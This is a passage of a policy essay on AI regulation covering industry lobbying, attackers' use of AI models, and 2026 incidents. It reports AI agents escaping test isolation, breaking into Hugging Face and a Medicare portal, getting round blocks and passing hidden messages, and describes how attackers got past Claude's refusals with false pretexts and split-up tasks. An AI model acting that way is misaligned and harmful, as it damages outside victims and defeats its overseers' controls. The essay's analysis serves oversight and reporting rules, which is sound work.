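| California SB 1047 (2024): safety plans, and liability for catastrophic harm | Anthropic said, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
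| California SB 53 (2025): published safety frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead |
| New York RAISE Act (2025): similar duties | OpenAI and Anthropic, while asking for a federal law | Leading the Future, which announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026): limits on developers' liability for mass harm | OpenAI | Anthropic |
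| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |

Most of these positions point towards corrosive capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the most demanding bill and favoured removing the states' power to pass others. The liability limit in Illinois would have reduced what a developer risks by being careless. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but OpenAI has since favoured much weaker regulation, so his testimony is poor evidence that the company still wants strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors in recent decades, which is mostly consistent with the table.

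Anthropic is the exception, and its record is the best evidence for people who suspect that a leading developer wants rules that exclude others. But its positions don't fit that theory very well. Anthropic opposed a limit on liability that would have protected it too, which a company interested only in its own costs would have had little reason to do. It also doesn't oppose all federal override, since its own draft bill would displace some state laws.

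The companies have had mixed success. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after most of the industry had campaigned against it. The industry's influence is easy to show, but Newsom gave his own reason for the veto, which was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. To establish capture, a critic would need to show that the lobbying changed his mind and that Californians are less safe as a result. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure duties and dropped most of the liability.

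The federal campaign against state AI laws failed in Congress, where the House passed a ten-year ban on such laws in May 2025 but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The companies then got part of what they wanted from the president. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had all complained that differing state laws would make compliance difficult, and that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 intended to limit such laws. But an order can't repeal a state statute, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, in a weaker form than the legislature had passed. Leading the Future's announcement had not stopped the bill, though the pressure may have helped weaken it.

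Nvidia's lobbying seems to have been more successful. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to at least $4.9 million in 2025, while export controls were keeping its most advanced chips out of China and costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, in return for the government receiving a quarter of the revenue. The timing suggests that lobbying may have helped, but the revenue also gave the government its own reason to allow the sales.

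Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the clearest case of lobbying spending that failed to protect a company. Midway through the half-year in which Anthropic spent the most on lobbying, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took two of the company's models offline. Some of the later spending was probably a response to the controls. A rise in lobbying is therefore an unreliable sign of growing power, since companies also lobby more when they are in trouble.

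Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies lobby as much to win government support as to deter regulation. Their lobbying covers data centres, energy and government contracts, among other subjects.

### The cartel charge

In September 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, alleged that safety rules were an attempt to create a cartel. He had made a similar complaint in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups.

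The cartel charge fits some proposals much better than others. SB 53 doesn't limit output, since a developer that has published its safety framework may release as many models as it likes. A pacing agreement would limit output, a concern Sacks shares with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Anyone answering him should therefore say which rule they are defending.

Amodei responded to the 2025 accusation in a public statement, saying that Anthropic had no interest in harming start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The first point is reasonable for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't apply to one that wants to replace Claude. The exemption has the same weakness, because a successful competitor would outgrow it. On pacing, he can cite his stated preference for a law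 over a private agreement.

Critics also cite financial and personal ties between safety advocates, Anthropic and government. Such a tie may give someone access or a reason to be lenient, and it should be disclosed, but it doesn't show that the person changed a rule or that the rule was bad. The same standard should apply to companies that want less regulation, which have ties of their own. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company. Another interviewee recalled that a senior aide to the Democratic leader in the US Senate had gone to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum.

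Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the 100 articles they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases, the official held a stake in a company while in office. This is a small sample of prominent people, but a current shareholding is more worrying than a past job, since the official can gain directly from a decision.

The opponents of regulation also profit from their position. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down. Without regulation, Meta would save the cost of outside tests, and venture capital firms own shares in companies that would have to comply. Gomez, who used the word "cartel" before most others, runs a competitor of the companies he accused. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't make Amodei's wrong.

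### Deregulation as capture

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri argues that governments have accepted the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief survives because it suits companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer a simple story. As an example of the companies' role, he quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

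The belief rests on three assumptions, and Abiri disputes each one. The first is that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a few months gained by cutting oversight would soon be worth very little. The second is that regulation slows innovation, but he thinks clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri argues that it makes a country less safe by removing checks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and, eventually, systems that nobody can control.

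Abiri's first reply is his strongest, but his opponents can use the same fact, because even a short delay might lose a small American lead. The disagreement therefore depends on how long a given rule would delay developers. A duty to report break-ins takes some staff time but causes almost no delay. A 90-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successor would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead of six to 12 months, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Abiri's argument works well against people who cite the race to oppose reporting duties, but less well against those who cite it to oppose limits on the speed of development.

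The second reply is weaker, because much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, and a car manufacturer's experience with emission standards may not apply to AI. The third reply depends on which rule is removed. Removing a requirement to protect model weights would probably help thieves, but removing badly designed paperwork might not affect security.

The two-part test for whether an expensive licence counts as capture also applies to deregulation. Companies sought a ban on state laws, but Congress refused. Trump's order of December 2025 is a better candidate for capture, since it gave the companies something they had asked for. But Trump had campaigned on loosening AI rules and might have signed the order without any lobbying. A critic would also have to identify a state law that the order blocked or weakened, and an attack or accident that the law would have made less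 likely.

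## Attackers who use AI models

Whether a rule for AI developers prevents an attack depends partly on what else the attacker could use. A fraud gang that loses its account with a strong hosted model will reach far fewer victims if it has to go back to writing every message by hand, but the rule achieves very little if the gang moves to a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors.

| Attacker's route | What a licence or industry standard could require | Whom it would bind | What the attacker could switch to |
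|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a hosted model | Identity checks, monitoring, bans, warnings to other developers | The developer | A stolen account, another developer, an open-weight model |
| Service in another country | The same, as a condition of selling to local customers | Foreign developers that want those customers | A foreign developer that doesn't want them |
| Open-weight model | Tests before release, and permission to publish | The developer, until release | A model published abroad, or one already downloaded |
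| Stolen weights | Protection against hackers and disloyal staff | The developer and anyone else who holds a copy | An open-weight model, or imitating the model through ordinary accounts |
| No advanced AI | Nothing | Nobody in the AI industry | No need to switch |

### Accounts with a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude to break into organizations' computers. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

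The spies first had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They claimed to work for real cybersecurity companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

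Anthropic's controls failed at first, and Claude helped the spies get into real organizations. The attack then went on long enough for the controls to detect it. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have noticed the pattern or cut them off. It is hard to say how many of the 30 targets the controls protected, partly because false results from Claude, such as passwords that didn't work, also hindered the spies.

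A licence that required developers to monitor for misuse would have changed nothing in this case, because Anthropic already did so. A stricter condition might have helped, such as a duty to look for suspicious patterns across many sessions instead of judging each request separately. Anthropic said afterwards that it was working on earlier detection of autonomous attacks, and a regulator could make less careful developers do the same. However, developers would then have to examine more of their innocent customers' activity.

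Developers can also check who their customers are, but attackers avoid these checks by stealing someone else's access. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with an API key, a secret code much like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who worked alone and used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organizations. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity seemed to come from the victim.

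A rule could require developers to suspend an API key when its use suddenly changes. Attackers often get keys that customers have accidentally left in published code or phone apps, and the rule would do less to prevent that. Most of these customers are not frontier developers, so a law on frontier AI would not bind them.

### What threat reports leave out

Nearly all the evidence about misuse comes from developers, and each developer can see misuse only on its own services. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. We can't infer from that figure how common such misuse is, because one group may use thousands of accounts and a careful attacker may never be banned. Anthropic also says the cases in its September 2026 report are notable, not typical.

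A developer that catches a malicious user may still miss most of the operation. One network of fake dating apps used Claude to run its invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The network used another company's model to suggest replies for the people it employed, and an image model to make the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic shared what it found with the other developers. A standard requiring developers to share such findings would add little expense, and it would help most against operations that, like this one, are spread across several companies' models.

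Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American testing unit CAISI, measure what models can do in a laboratory. Their tests show what attackers could achieve but not how many are trying. Nobody has a count of attacks that use open-weight models. If developers report more misuse next year, attackers may be using hosted models more, or developers may have become better at catching them.

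### Looking for weaker safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 report contains unusually direct evidence that people compare AI models' safeguards and switch to models with weaker ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on these to be weaker.

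Zhipu was trying to copy a model, but a criminal who wanted to break into a bank could make the same comparison. If every American developer had protected its models as well as Anthropic protected Fable, Zhipu would have had no easier American model to turn to. This is a good reason to want a common standard rather than rely on a few careful companies. The standard would also need to cover older models, since one of Zhipu's two substitutes came from Anthropic itself.

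Banning accounts has similar limits. Anthropic says it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, so they deserve some caution. However, The Decoder reports that a US official has made a similar accusation against another Chinese developer, Moonshot.

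An attacker could instead sign up with a foreign developer that doesn't want American customers and so can ignore American rules. But the attacker may still end up using an American model without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and believed that Kimi, Moonshot's model, was doing the analysis. As long as foreign developers pass requests to American models, controls in the United States will affect some people who never signed up for an American service.

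### Open-weight models

An attacker who wants to avoid all monitoring can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its safety controls. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) cites a study that found this could cost less than $200 for one of Meta's models. Sometimes attackers don't need to remove the controls. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got round the refusal by asking again a few times.

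A licence could require a developer to test an open-weight model and forbid publication if the results were bad. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot has published the weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so few criminals could run the model at home. A rule might therefore still reach some users after release by making companies that rent out computers check their customers' identities. But an attacker could rent abroad, use a stolen account or settle for a smaller model.

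Kimi K3 is good enough at hacking to be a security concern, though well behind the best closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu had released a month earlier, and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-defended company.

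In a harder test, the agencies gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models got as far as running code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. This suggests that in July 2026, an attacker who switched to an open-weight model would still have been much less able to carry out some of the most serious attacks.

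### How much time a gate could buy

A gate is a test that a developer must pass, or a permission it must get, before releasing a model. If a gate covers only closed models, it can keep an ability from attackers only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. So how long the gate helps depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

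Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in overall ability since January 2026. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the gap AISI measured had narrowed. The two organizations use different tests, and the choice of test matters a lot because a model can catch up at hacking without catching up at everything else. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, but it was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

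Suppose that on 1 January a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and lets defenders use it immediately. By AISI's figures, an equally good open-weight model would appear between 1 May and 1 August. A bank that needs three months to find and fix its flaws would finish on 1 April, with one to four months to spare. A hospital that needs nine months, perhaps because it has to replace old equipment, would finish on 1 October, two to five months after attackers got the open-weight model.

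If a rule kept the closed model from the public for 90 days, the bank would be ready just as the model was released. Withholding the model for a year would not protect the hospital, because attackers could use the open-weight model from 1 August at the latest. The rule would also have to delay the open-weight model to give the hospital enough time, and that model's developer may be in a country where the rule doesn't apply.

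The gap between open-weight and closed models might grow if closed developers released less. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it attributed to Chinese developers targeted its public models, and that it saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which aren't public. Developers that train models on Claude's outputs might need longer to match a model they can't query. But AISI says its tests probably understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability seen in two closed models in April 2026. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the upper end.

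### Stolen weights

Theft would end the waiting period early. If thieves copied the weights of the model in the example on 1 February, they would have it three to six months before an open-weight equivalent appeared. Rules on weight security therefore protect whatever delay a gate creates, and a government that imposes a long gate without such rules could mainly delay honest customers.

Anderljung and Korinek want security standards to rise with a model's abilities. A licence could, for example, require protection against criminal gangs and disloyal staff for most frontier models, and against foreign intelligence services for the most dangerous ones. Rules should work better against theft of a model's weights than against misuse, because the developer controls the computers that hold the weights and chooses who may use them. Rules could also make developers spend more on security than their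 own losses from a theft would justify.

The same standard should apply to outsiders with early access. In one case from 2026, Russian-speaking criminals tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the API keys it held, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says they wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. They wanted to use the model, not necessarily to copy it, but thieves could target outsiders who hold model weights in the same way.

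Better weight security would not stop distillation, because the imitator trains on the model's answers and doesn't need its weights. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's campaign. It also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. A licence would have to require account controls as well as weight security, or imitators could still copy much of what makes the weights valuable, even if the developer protected them perfectly.

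### Licensing or stronger defences?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing is neither feasible nor effective, and that governments should strengthen defences instead. Licensing can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only if it covers everyone who could build a model with that ability. As training gets cheaper, more people could build one, so the authorities would have to watch more computers, and a single developer that escaped them could publish its weights for everybody. Fixing a flaw in a server protects it from attacks that rely on that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses, so this defence doesn't depend on finding every developer.

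Figures from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) show how quickly the problem could grow. The paper assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before and better methods make that computing 2.8 times as effective, so the same money goes about 3.9 times as far. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $26 million next year and $6.5 million the year after.

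This would also undermine a fixed licensing threshold. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 3.6 × 10^25 in a year, so its developer would no longer need a licence. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to license many more companies.

Gundlach and colleagues also expect the leaders' advantage to shrink eventually. They use a standard formula for how a model's error falls as its developer uses more computing power, C:

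Error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of computing removes. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the rest of the error by about 30%. If the removable error starts at 100, the first three tenfold increases cut it by about 30, 21 and 15 points. A company that keeps spending more therefore gains less and less over a developer with a fixed budget. With the paper's main figures, the company's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then declines. With an older estimate of how error falls, it peaks after about ten years.

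"Error" here means how badly a model predicts text, which may not show how well it can hack. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for newer training methods that don't rely on imitating human text, or for contests between opponents. In hacking, a small advantage could decide whether the attacker or the defender finds a flaw first.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that licensing can't keep an ability away from attackers permanently. Anderljung and Korinek, who favour licensing, say an open model took about two years to match GPT-3, and the gap is now months. But a rule can be worth having even if it only delays attackers or makes their work more expensive.

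Anthropic points out that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the payoff largely unchanged, which makes it profitable to attack more victims. Controls that raise the cost should make some of these attacks unprofitable again. Suppose a criminal expects to make $1,000 from a small shop. An attack that takes $1,500 of skilled labour isn't worthwhile, but with a strong hosted model it might cost $600. If controls push the criminal to a method that costs $1,100, the shop is no longer worth attacking, but a company from which the criminal expects $100,000 still is.

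An attacker using an open model instead of a closed one would lose time and fail more often, but would not pay more for computing. In AISI's simulated attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with a closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 in one of ten. If such small samples are a fair guide, an attacker using Kimi K3 would need six or seven times as many attempts for each success, and each failed attempt would give a real company another chance to notice the attack.

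Licensing and defence can be combined. The time gained by licensing is useful only if defenders use it, and Anderljung and Korinek want people to use models that find software flaws to fix those flaws before hackers get the same models. The disagreement is mostly about priorities. A licence that shuts out competitors and delays attackers by three months might be worse value than spending the same money on replacing the hospital's old equipment. The new equipment would keep protecting the hospital after the open-weight model arrived.

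### Unpatched software and stolen passwords

Many attacks succeed because somebody reused a password or never installed an update. Criminals searched the internet for such openings long before they had AI models. Even GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools, and Anthropic says that the attackers in its 2026 cases used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails.

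If a company leaves a remote-access server unpatched, licensing might stop an attacker from using the best hosted model to find it, but an open-weight model or an ordinary scanning program could still do so. AI mainly makes attacks faster and increases the number of victims. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two or three hours, and individuals who attacked dozens of organizations at once. Rules for developers could slow these attackers down, but others could still break into the unpatched server.

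Closing this gap requires rules for others, such as making software companies fix known flaws promptly, or making hospitals and banks install the fixes and ask for more than a password at login. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that concern about frontier models may draw attention away from basic measures like these. Governments can in principle regulate frontier models and require basic security, but ministers and legislators have limited time, and a dispute over who may use the newest model attracts far more of it than a hospital's login system.

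Patching helps least when the defenders don't yet know about the flaw. Anthropic says that none of the 2026 operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but its report describes a Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents found what may be more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. No fix exists for such a flaw until somebody reports it to the manufacturer, and until then it matters a good deal whether the attackers or the defenders have the better model.

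## Developers' own agents and the reporting of incidents

Rules against misuse are weak partly because an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another. This problem does not arise when a developer's own agents break into somebody's computers, because there is no outside attacker. The developer sets the task, runs the agents and can turn them off. It would also hold the licence or help write the industry standard, so a rule would bind the party best able to prevent the harm.

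Developers have the most to lose from a strict rule. If they write the standard, they decide how well to isolate their tests, which failures count as incidents and how soon to report them. They also keep the logs that would show whether they complied.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping from the isolated test environment on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. According to Fortune (2026), an employee who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident said that the agent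 "wasn't trying to break things".

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it announced the attack on 16 July and told law enforcement. It didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the test run, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

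OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In May, agents in training runs started leaving one another messages on an internal server, and an internal team noticed some of this, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders investigating a security alert found agents doing much the same in a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the flaws it knew about. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

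Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the warning signs. OpenAI concedes only that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

### Other developers, other victims

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

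Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too. TechRadar's writer says the four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but that figure deserves some caution because he co-founded a security company that sells protection against such attacks.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | How it came to light | Main AI reporting rule at the time |
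|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found it and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents and told Hugging Face on 20 July | California's, for "critical" incidents only |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | The same |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | It went unnoticed for 72 days | The same |
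| Breach involving Google's Gemini | May | Google took about four months to confirm it | The same |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI had found it by 12 August and told the government on 10 September | The same; Australia had none |

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. As signed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is hurt. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that neither of its two break-ins qualified. The law never requires a developer to tell the victim.

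### The delay in reporting the Medicare break-in

The Australian incident is the best one for testing a deadline, because newly released government emails show what happened on both sides. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It tried a public website with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site refused some requests, the agent got round the block, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

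The damage seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which had found the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September, Australian time, using a mailbox for security tips from the public. The company explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

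Services Australia then added its own delays. Its staff first saw the email in a daily check of the mailbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so the agency, like the company, had an interest in controlling the news.

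| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not documented the break-in | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI knew and the government did not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia was finding, reading and checking the email | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

A 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline, which New York's law will impose from January, would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Ordinary cybersecurity laws can be stricter still. Cyprus requires an early warning within six hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). But such laws usually bind the organization under attack, and Services Australia couldn't have reported the break-in because it hadn't noticed it.

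None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 55 days, because they all start when somebody discovers the incident. A deadline alone even favours developers that don't look for incidents. OpenAI had something embarrassing to report because it searched its records, and a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report.

A better rule would also make developers check their agents' logs within a fixed time. If OpenAI had been required to check within 30 days of the run and report within 72 hours, the government would have heard by 21 July, 51 days earlier than it did. Developers would object to the cost of searching so many runs, although much of the search could be automated.

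### What the Australian review recommended

The government ordered a rapid review of whether reporting duties, information-sharing and criminal penalties were adequate. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the review's *Terms of Reference* on 24 September. Until then, developers had decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

The review produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all in November. But accepting them created no new duty, and the recommendation on reporting names neither a number of days nor a starting date. (Australia's proposed regulator is a matter for the section on safeguards.)

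The review also asked officials to examine a new offence of "failure to prevent", for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Existing law seems to fit these incidents badly, because bans on computer intrusion, such as Australia's, are hard to apply when no person meant to intrude. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, calls this unclear. The Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show whether the agent broke the law.

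Several recommendations were for the government itself, such as improving basic defences and making fewer systems reachable from the internet. These would help against every attacker, including those without AI. But the review was not fully independent, because the department carried it out with Services Australia, the agency whose staff had taken a day and a half to open the email.

### What a different author might have required

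OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. An industry standard would therefore probably include some duty to report, and the planned industry body intends to include one. Who wrote the rule would matter more for how it defined an incident and what happened after a report.

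On 16 October three American agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing agents. The practices define near misses and "control incidents", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition of a control incident is much broader than California's wording because nobody has to be hurt. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server in late June would count, even though no outsider had suffered yet. The Medicare break-in would probably count because the operator's limits can be implicit and OpenAI says it never authorized what the agent did.

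The definition excludes agents that outsiders have tricked with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those agents' actions as instructed. A TechRadar writer objects that this is a blind spot for victims. The objection is reasonable, because victims need a warning regardless of who instructed the agent.

Near-miss reports could have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the server takeover on 5 July. If it had been required to report the takeover within 72 hours to a regulator with the power to stop a test, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The regulator would still have had to recognize the danger, and OpenAI says its own incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

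A duty to isolate tests would need someone to check compliance, because OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they were already isolating theirs. In Anthropic's case, an inspector could have tried to open an outside website from a test machine. Checking OpenAI's environment would have been much harder, because its agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

Isolation would not have helped in the Medicare case, since the agent needed the internet for its research. A rule for such agents would have to limit what they may do online and require developers to monitor them. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack. A monitor that only raises an alarm would not spoil a test of a model's hacking ability, as safeguards that make the model refuse would. Rebecca Johnson of the University of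 Sydney similarly told The Straits Times, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, that tests should examine how agents complete a task as well as whether they complete it.

Developers would probably accept most of these duties, because an escape is embarrassing and ruins the test. They have more reason to resist an investigator they didn't choose, or an official who can halt an expensive training run. Under the American agencies' practices, a company would restart a test only when its own leadership is satisfied, a standard that OpenAI's restart on 7 July might well have met.

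Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside each company would only partly help. He compares them to the supervisors whom the US government stations in large banks, and they would report incidents as they happened, according to Holland & Knight. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have questioned the advice to let the test continue, but unless a law gave evaluators more power, the company could have ignored the objection.

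### What the companies did unprompted

OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the Medicare break-in at all. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing, and no Australian rule required a report. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also told the maker of its server software about a flaw the agents had found.

OpenAI did much more after the attack. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the unreleased model on 25 July. According to Holland & Knight, it also paused work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. No regulator ordered these pauses. They delayed OpenAI while competitors could continue, which is some evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone. But they came after the harm, when OpenAI was under intense public pressure, so they are weaker evidence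 of what a company would do after a near miss that nobody else knew about.

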